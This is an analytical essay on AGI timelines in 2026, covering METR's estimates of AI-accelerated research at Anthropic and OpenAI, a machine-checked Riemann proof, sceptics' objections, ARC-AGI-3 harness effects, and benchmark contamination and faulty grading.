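OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), is more informative because it breaks the work down by length and type of task. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. The company cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved,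 which could explain part of the rise.

Researchers value the agents. When asked how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the agents for three months, researchers gave a median answer of 40%. In a separate question about computing power, the median was 30%. But according to the Russian report, OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind the company's GPT-6 models.

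### Twice as fast at Anthropic?

Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

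METR's researchers then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined data on unreleased models. They published the results on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their main estimate compares the company's current pace with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) report the figures.

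| What METR estimated | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement, on well-specified tasks | About 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's models on its version of the ECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The last row matters most for a forecast of AGI because any company might build it first. METR suggests that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Naam adds that Anthropic was catching up, and a company doing so can improve faster than the frontier does.

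*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by thezvi, who expects the worst from the trend, argues that unreleased internal models rule out the view that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That view is defensible if only public models are counted.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but this is the least certain part of its analysis. If Anthropic is moving at double its old pace, AI would supply 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without AI the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. If the true pace is only 1.3 times the old one, AI would supply about 0.24 of the extra 0.3. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Naam reports that economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up.

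Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" to go faster. He may well be right, but readers still have to rely largely on METR's word for the figure of two.

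A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Will the speed-up feed itself?

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right, working 12 times as fast at some tasks would not necessarily make the company progress 12 times as fast.

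Suppose that AI speeds up 55% of the work of building a model by a factor of 12 and leaves the other 45% alone, perhaps because it consists of waiting for experiments to finish. The whole job then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half. Even if AI did its 55% instantly, the job would still take 0.45 of the original time, which is a speed-up of about 2.2. To go further, AI has to take over more of the remaining work.

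In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies this feedback loop, divides it into three stages. Better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Progress keeps accelerating without extra computing power only if the whole loop is strong enough, so a weak stage can stop the acceleration. Davidson substantially revised his view of the first stage, where a moderate improvement in models came with a large increase in research labour.

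He was more cautious about the second. A doubling of pace rules out the view that labour counts for almost nothing without more computing power to run experiments. But a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, which he had always thought more plausible. Some methods may also work only at very large scale, so discovering them would require larger training runs. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind several times during the assessment and wasn't confident.

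Davidson now expects AI research to be automated much sooner. He also thinks an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration after that automation, is more likely than he did before, though this view has shifted less. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, went further and wrote that the explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects his and other alarmed reactions.

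### The same models at work

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the charts mislead people about what AI can do in practice. He uses figures that Google and OpenAI have released about their own staff's use of AI. He calculates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates made by converting ECI scores into METR horizons are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

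METR's method explains some of this. It measures how long tasks take generally skilled people, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. A task that takes METR's tester five hours might take half an hour inside OpenAI. That leaves a three- to fourfold gap, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so a lower starting point alone would delay the forecast by only 20 months if horizons double every four months, or 35 months if they double every seven. Naam's more serious claim is that real-world horizons also grow more slowly. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

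OpenAI's table shows faster progress at lower success rates. By October, agents completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, compared with 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March. They did better on tasks twice as long, so the length they could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. If the mix of tasks stayed the same, that is at least as fast as METR's older pace. Both findings could be true if agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at easy ones. That would be much more useful to a laboratory that can run ten attempts and keep the best than to a hospital.

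### Proofs that a computer can check

The rise has been steepest in mathematics. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had managed, after which Epoch declared the test saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors and cut the set to 43 problems, but those changes can't plausibly account for so large a rise.

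A more famous result followed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards a promising approach. By his account, Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

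He published the proof, about 17 million lines long, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each deduction. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the two organisations that look after Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it a day later. The main risks with a long machine-checked proof are that the checker misses a faulty step or that the proof establishes something subtly different from the famous statement. Several independently written checkers accepted this proof, which guards against a missed error. The reviewers also checked that its statement matched Mathlib's version of the hypothesis and that it used no extra assumptions.

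Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had successfully completed another series of checks by 27 November. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

The proof is therefore very probably correct, although nobody yet fully understands it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, was "super excited" but found the proof's origin "slightly unsatisfying". The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for solving the problem, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general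 acceptance by mathematicians.

The result weakens the common objection that models only recombine what people have already worked out. It also shows a limit of the time horizon measure, which depends on how long each task takes a person, because nobody had completed this one. Musk took the proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. According to NDTV (2026), LeCun replied that AI still can't learn to drive the way a teenager does.

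Claude could use Lean to check whether each step held, repeatedly and with little effort. Physicists have no similar tool for checking whether a theory describes the world. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran presented an 83-page paper, written with GPT-6 Astra, on a new mathematical approach to quantum gravity. Inc. Russia describes the work as still a matter of scientific debate, and points out that AI can't shorten the experiments that physics, chemistry and biology depend on.

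### The weakest step

The argument is weakest at the fifth step, where it moves from rapid progress on tasks with checkable results to AGI. METR tested this step in its November update by asking models to design new evaluations of AI, which is everyday work at METR. The models can finish week-long programming tasks, but Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of their designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

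In July, Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on such questions, reviewed the evidence of acceleration and thought it less decisive than it first appears. He counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI (Wiblin, 2026). Whether high scores carry over to ordinary jobs is partly a question about tests, but forecasters can't derive a date from the seven doublings without answering it.

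Supporters can reply that the fourth step closes the gap. If AI doubles or triples the pace of research, researchers will learn sooner how to train judgement, lasting memory or whatever else is missing. This is a good reason to expect earlier dates than the old trend gives. But the argument relies on AI helping to choose what to try, and so far it has helped most with carrying it out. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than the models at judging which ideas are worth testing. One of them, who works on the first stage of training, was not at all sure this would stay true for long.

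How much the weakness matters depends on the definition of AGI. Two or three more years of the present trend could plausibly produce much of what Amodei calls powerful AI. But Hassabis's standard includes continual learning, and METR's time horizon could reach 2,000 hours without any model being capable of it.

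## What do sceptical researchers say is missing?

Most sceptics accept that scores on tasks with checkable answers are rising fast, but they argue that today's models lack some ability that more of the same training won't supply. They disagree about which one, and the results of 2026 have weakened some of their arguments far more than others.

### LeCun: a model of the world

LeCun argues that large language models can't build a world model, an internal model of how surroundings change that lets a person or machine predict the results of its actions. Someone carrying a full cup through a doorway, for example, predicts that the coffee will spill if they turn too fast, so they slow down. LeCun says that planning is impossible without a world model, and that language models can't build one because text leaves out most of what a toddler knows about objects. Kahn reports that LeCun said at Davos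 that language models had succeeded "because language is easy".

A language model chooses its next word from a fixed list, so it can give every candidate a probability. Nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video, and most of the differences between them, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, don't matter. A system that has to predict each pixel uses much of its computation on details that nobody could predict.

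LeCun's alternative is to predict a description of the scene. In the design he favours, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, an encoder E turns what the camera sees, x, into a list of numbers that describes it. A predictor P takes this description and an action a, and estimates the description of the next scene, x′. Training makes the following error as small as possible:

error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(x′)‖²

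Because the error compares descriptions, the encoder can omit details such as individual leaves. If a glass falls off a table, the system has to predict broken glass on the floor, but not where each shard will land. To plan, the system uses the predictor to test sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. An encoder that described every scene identically would have zero error but capture no information about them, so training needs an extra constraint to prevent this. After leaving Meta, LeCun founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to develop world models from video.

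He supports the argument with a comparison between a language model and a four-year-old, which CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI” tuyên bố*, a Vietnamese news report, sets out:

- **Language model:** 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) × 3 bytes each = 60 terabytes (TB)
- **Child:** 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve = 115 TB

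CafeF rounds both totals to about 100 TB, which is more accurate for a model trained on 30 trillion tokens (90 TB). On either count, the child has taken in at least as much raw data through sight as a large model gets from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that adding more text won't produce human-level intelligence.

The byte count is weak evidence for this. Visual data is highly redundant, because the view from a pram hardly changes from one second to the next. If a good compressor could shrink the child's data to a hundredth of its size and the text to a quarter, the child would have 1.15 TB and the model 15 TB, or 13 times as much. LeCun's supporters can answer that repetition is useful, since a child learns that objects persist by seeing them persist, but that is an argument about what the data contains, and the number of bytes adds little to it.

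People born blind are a harder problem for the comparison. They receive none of the 115 TB of visual data and reason normally, so that data can't be necessary for human intelligence. But they still touch things, move about and find out what happens when they drop a spoon, so their example doesn't refute LeCun's broader idea that a mind has to learn by acting in the world.

This year's evidence on the broader idea is mixed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models", writing down the rules in a shorthand of its own. Given software that let it run code, Astra wrote one program to model the guards' patrols in a maze game and another to check its predictions against what it saw. That is a world model by any ordinary meaning of the term, so LeCun's claim is too strong as he states it. But nothing in these games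 moves until the player acts, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which isn't true in a kitchen or on a road.

LeCun's best evidence comes from the physical world. Two days after Anthropic's mathematician announced the Riemann proof, LeCun pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Carmakers have billions of hours of data and still have no car at level 5, the grade for a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. NDTV quotes a reader's reply that the teenager had 17 years of training. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 100,000 hours, so a carmaker with a billion hours still has 10,000 times as much. Another reader objected that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. These services show that level 5 is a demanding standard, but they don't explain why the cars needed so much data.

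How far this delays AGI depends on the definition. If AGI means matching people across mental work, LeCun also has to show that a poor grasp of physics would hold a system back at law or accounting, and neither the four-year-old nor the teenage driver shows that. (He has a separate objection, that "general" intelligence is a confused idea.)

### Sutton: learning from consequences

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, called large language models a "dead end" in the autumn of 2025, as Fortune (2025) noted. He objects that, in the first stage of training, a model gets credit for correctly predicting the next word of a text, even when that means repeating the writer's mistake. It doesn't try something, see that it failed and do better next time. Sutton thinks intelligence consists largely of learning this way in pursuit of a goal.

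But developers now add reinforcement learning, his own field, in which models learn from the consequences of what they do. This has taken them well past imitation. A system that could only copy mathematicians would be unlikely to prove the Riemann hypothesis, since no mathematician has proved it.

The objection still holds in part, because people have to build the situations in which the model learns. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on how AI companies pay doctors and other specialists to write questions and examples of good reasoning. Millidge compares this to the era of expert systems, when programmers wrote specialists' rules into software by hand, and suspects that models still lack the "critical core of learning". The suspicion is reasonable, though it made Millidge's expected dates only slightly later. This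 kind of learning also ends when training does, so an agent that ruins a customer's spreadsheet will be no more careful a month later unless its developer trains it again.

### Marcus: outside the training data

Gary Marcus argues that neural networks do well on cases that lie between their training examples but fail unpredictably on cases beyond them.

For example, suppose a small network learns to copy binary numbers, and every number in its training data is even. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the rule "end with 0" fits the data just as well as the rule "copy the last digit". Given 0111, which is 7, the network may return 0110, which is 6. A child who understood the word "copy" wouldn't do this. More even examples would not reveal the fault. Marcus thinks that the same thing happens in large models, but that their training data is so broad that users rarely go beyond it.

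The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) similarly says in *ARC-AGI-3* that models that have been through only the first stage of training are limited to memorising patterns and interpolating between them. Its evidence is their performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles from 2019 in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle, but in March 2026 the latest of these models still did poorly.

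Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did much better. The foundation accepts that they have some "fluid intelligence", the ability to handle what is new to them, and says this began with OpenAI's o1 and o3. People now use reasoning models, so the simple form of Marcus's objection is out of date.

A narrower version of the objection remains. The foundation argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they already know a lot about it and their answers can be checked exactly. Developers can also expand the training data until it covers the test. They have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, and then they train on the results, millions of times if necessary. The foundation believes this happened to its first two tests, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly assumed which number stood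 for which colour, although the prompt mentioned neither the colour code nor the test's name.

The Riemann proof fits the narrower version, since mathematics is well documented and Lean checks every step. Astra's success at unfamiliar games fits it less well, because the designers made the private games unlike both the published ones and existing video games. But outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data, so they can't rule out that Astra practised extensively on similar games. Astra's progress was also uneven. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra had got worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts, all of which a rise in general ability should have improved.

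Marcus's argument is hard to disprove because a sceptic can explain away any success by supposing that the training data was broader than anyone thought. To test the argument, someone has to name in advance a task that models should fail, and then keep the details secret.

### Chollet: how fast a system learns

François Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he measures by how efficiently a system learns something new. Enough practice data can make a system skilled at a task, so an excellent result at a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence. His foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". In late 2025 he still held that the first stage of training had "plateaued on true generalization", according to the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025).

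ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, applies the definition through games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to explore, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so a player who got through the first level by luck will soon get stuck.

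The score depends on how many moves the player makes, and thinking between moves doesn't lower it. For each level, the foundation divides a human baseline by the player's number of moves and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 moves, a player who takes 20 gets 25% and one who takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, so a player who matches the baseline on the first three and then gives up scores 6/15, or 40%. A total of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean the system won 62.7% of the games.

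The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best AI system in a July 2025 preview scored 12.58%. It was a small network that learned the games by reinforcement learning. General-purpose models did far worse on the full test in March. The scores below come from the foundation's semi-private games, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers to test their models.

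| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| Between March and July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.4% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's own memory management | 99.9% |

The early scores vary a little. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a best score of 0.37% at launch, measured against the second-best of ten human players. The foundation's April paper gives a higher figure for Opus 4.6, probably because the paper uses an easier baseline. Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

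When the test came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Six months later, the best score on the standard harness had risen more than 100-fold.

The number of moves Astra needed weakens his objection more than its overall result does. With OpenAI's memory management, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but Astra was more efficient on this test.

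But moves are only one kind of efficiency. The foundation also mentions data, time, computing power and risk in its account of intelligence. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. Human testers received about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed, so Astra cost roughly 20 times as much as a person. I expect that part of the objection to fade, because the price of a given level of AI performance tends to fall quickly.

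ARC Prize called the result a step change but did not call Astra AGI, because the games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and definite endings. It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so this position is not a new standard. It is considering testing open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement next. Most people could do neither, so these tests would differ from its puzzles that untrained people find easy.

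### 62.7% or 99.9%?

The gap between Astra's two scores comes from the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and steps.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, before Astra. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. A single screen takes at least 64 × 64 = 4,096 characters, so the record could hold no more than 42 screens. One level of a game called vc33 takes a person about 50 moves, so even a model that played as well as a person could lose the record of how the level began before finishing it.

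OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. With OpenAI's settings, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort tested, including none. On the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. Oddly, it did better there with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). Perhaps a model that can't reason privately writes more of its reasoning into its reply, which the standard harness keeps. This guess fits OpenAI's complaint.

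So most of the 37-point gap reflects the loss of earlier reasoning and doesn't show that OpenAI coached Astra through the games. ARC Prize originally worried, with good reason, about harnesses that people write for particular games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Being able to remember earlier reasoning isn't tailored to any one game, and every human tester could do it. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims its software raised Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. That claim is more doubtful because it is a vendor's account of its own product.

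ARC Prize answers that a future AGI should manage on the standard harness, and that companies' models can be compared only under the same conditions. The second point is right. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with OpenAI's settings to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness, and TNW admits that it did too. On the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. With OpenAI's settings, Astra scores 99.9% and Sol would score roughly 30%, according to an OpenAI estimate quoted by intenex, a Hacker News commenter. Astra does far better in both comparisons.

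The 99.9% figure seems fairer for comparing Astra with a person. Neither score shows that Astra can learn permanently, because it only has to remember things until the game ends.

### Karpathy: the intern who forgets

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, said in October 2025 that AI agents "just don't work" and that fixing them would take about a decade. By "agent" he meant something like an employee or intern you would hire (Willison, 2025). He complained that agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of input, couldn't use a computer properly and had no continual learning: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it" (Fortune, 2025).

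The last complaint, that models don't keep learning after release, follows from how companies build them. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the weights stay fixed after release. What a user says goes into the context window and is lost when the conversation ends, unless the software saves a note. Continuing to train the model is hard because new training tends to overwrite old abilities. It is also risky when millions of customers share one model, because one customer's mistakes or secrets could reach the others.

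Notes help, but they can't record everything people learn at work. After a year with the same clients, a good saleswoman can tell when a client's silence means no. She would have trouble writing down how she knows, and a new colleague who read her notes would still misjudge the first few calls.

One reply is that a large enough memory would substitute for continual learning. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thezvi cites Amodei's argument that in theory everything could go into the context window, and thinks developers could imitate continual learning much better than that if they tried. Astra's two scores partly support thezvi, since better memory handling made an enormous difference without any change to the weights. But the designers intended each game to take a person no more than about 20 minutes. A working year is about 6,000 times as long, and each round of summarising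 loses some information.

Most of Karpathy's list is now out of date. Agents use computers well enough that OpenAI advertises the ability, and they finish some tasks that take a person a week. OpenAI also says it has built a "research intern". But the intern still needs well-defined tasks and doesn't improve with practice, so the lack of continual learning is the one complaint on the list that still holds.

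Karpathy has changed his tone. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on the first stage of training. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he expected the next few years to be "especially formative" and said he had been in a "state of AI psychosis" since December. He doesn't appear to have given a new date. The remark cited as his prediction of AGI in a decade dates from October 2025 and was mainly about useful agents.

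### The same gaps, different dates

Hassabis's list of what is missing overlaps heavily with the sceptics'. It includes continual learning and long-term memory, which Karpathy also says are missing, and learning from a few examples, which is close to Chollet's complaint. Yet Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, seven years sooner than Karpathy, because he expects the research to take less time.

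Little separates the two estimates. Suppose that one breakthrough is missing and that the chance of finding it is the same every year. A median wait of two and a half years then implies a chance of about 24% a year, and a median wait of ten years implies about 7%. Neither man can support his figure with a trend line, because there is no data on breakthroughs that haven't happened. Even three years without a breakthrough wouldn't settle the matter. That would have a probability of about 44% on the shorter estimate and 81% on the longer one, so the evidence would favour the longer estimate by less than two to one.

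If AI is speeding up AI research, the chance should rise from year to year, which favours Hassabis. The speed-up helps much less if LeCun is right that the whole industry is "digging the same trench", because faster work on the current approach would not bring it any closer to the different method he thinks it needs.

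## Do high test scores show general ability?

In early February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in an essay in the journal *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. The four work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in the same journal that doing well on tests is different from coping flexibly with the world.

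### The exchange in Nature

Chen and colleagues use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argue that a machine needn't be good at everything, because no person is. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their main premise about evidence, that people judge each other's intelligence "from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", without looking inside anyone's head. They think people should judge machines the same way.

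Chen and colleagues sort the behaviour into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes for the University of California. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a March 2025 experiment, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The middle tier, expert performance, includes winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues think current models meet the lower two tiers, which is more than most people do.

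They answer most objections by comparing models to people. They compare models' tendency to make things up to people's false memories. They respond to the objection that models have no body with the example of Stephen Hawking, whose physical limits did not reduce his intelligence. They answer the objection that models need far more examples than a child does by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

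Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus define AGI differently in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply. They say the term originally meant robust competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. Benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers increasingly train models on the test questions or close imitations. The reply cites a medical study in which models kept answering accurately when key information was missing, but became unstable after minor changes to the questions. Models that can answer without that information have probably learned something about the test rather than learning medicine.

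The reply also argues that very different processes can produce the same answer. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that show people, including ones they haven't seen before, but nobody credits them with abstract thought. In another study, language models' judgments of which news sources were reliable often matched people's, but the models used different criteria. When there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident answers.

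Some of the reply's evidence now looks weak. It dismisses AI proofs of open mathematical problems as fast recombination of known techniques, but that description is harder to apply to November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It also cites an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but a forecast can't show what models can do.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as general intelligence, not about the facts. Both sides could accept that the same model can win an olympiad medal and make up a legal case. Chen and colleagues would say that clever people make mistakes too, whereas Quattrociocchi and colleagues count reliability as part of general intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's response to the essay, objects that it shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The shift matters for forecasts because an ordinary person has general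 intelligence but can't do most other people's jobs, so a machine could have it too and still fall short of OpenAI's definition of AGI.

The essay's definition of AGI also shifts. Daniel Story pointed out in the Daily Nous discussion that the authors define AGI by what humans can do, but treat it as bias when critics expect AGI to move and handle things as humans do.

In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked the premise about behaviour. He argued that a large enough table of questions and answers could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. People can trust behaviour as evidence about each other because they already know that others have similar brains and upbringings.

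That is a good objection to the essay's conclusion about intelligence, but it matters little to when AGI will arrive under most definitions in use. A system that ran a company well for ten years would have done the work even if its process were unlike human thought. Forecasters need to know whether models that do well on tests also do well outside them, and experiments can determine that.

### Leaked answers and faulty marking

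SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of AI programming, has 500 problems from real software projects. A model gets credit for a problem if its code passes automatic checks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it no longer measured coding ability well, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

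The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. (The rate for the other 362 is probably lower, because OpenAI picked the problems most likely to be faulty.)

Leaked problems push scores up and faulty checks push them down, but these errors don't cancel out near the top of the scale. A good programmer who had never seen the problems would lose marks on the faulty ones, while a model that remembered the original fix could pass them. Beyond a certain point, a higher score may show only that a model remembers the answers better. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

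### Tasks that are cleaner than the job

A test can be free of errors and still leave out the hard part of a job. OpenAI's GDPval consists of well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions, written by people with at least 14 years' experience. According to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the best models beat the human answers about 40% of the time when the test came out in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the human answer to the one from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time.

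The graders had also changed, from people for the original answers to AI for the later ones. But less than a year earlier, AI graders had still preferred the human work, so Wiblin is confident that the models improved a lot.

The tasks in a newer test called AA-Briefcase are closer to a month of work in fields such as product management. The model gets thousands of messy files and has to balance people's conflicting demands. Fable 5 again did best, but it completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time.

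The 95% and 3% figures measure different things, so the drop between them doesn't by itself show a collapse in performance. GDPval scores are based on which of two answers is better, while the 3% counts only tasks in which nothing was missing. If each task has 20 separate requirements and a model meets each one 84% of the time, it will meet all 20 in about 3% of tasks (0.84²⁰ ≈ 0.03). Such a model would be a useful assistant to somebody who could find and fix the three or so mistakes in each piece of work, but it couldn't replace that person.

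Other tests built from real assignments give results between these extremes. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that agents completed about one in four tasks in a University of California, Berkeley benchmark that used assignments from working professionals.

A writer at Epoch AI gave AI parts of their own job. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, wrote an article that looked fine but had so many problems of style and accuracy that the writer would rather have started again. Another system got stuck on the footnotes when copying part of an article from one website to another. The writer estimated a 5% chance that AI could write a usable article by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around the end of 2028. These are one person's impressions, but editors also judge articles this way, and no automatic check does.

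### Agents with a research question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Peter Kirgis and colleagues, tested agents on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents were given six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and the researchers who wrote each paper then graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent shadows a study that people have already done. The agents could not have read the answers in training, because the papers were unpublished. The graders knew the questions as well as anyone, because they had worked on them themselves.

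The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the graders rejected both papers outright. A second model, tested with different software as a check, failed in the same way.

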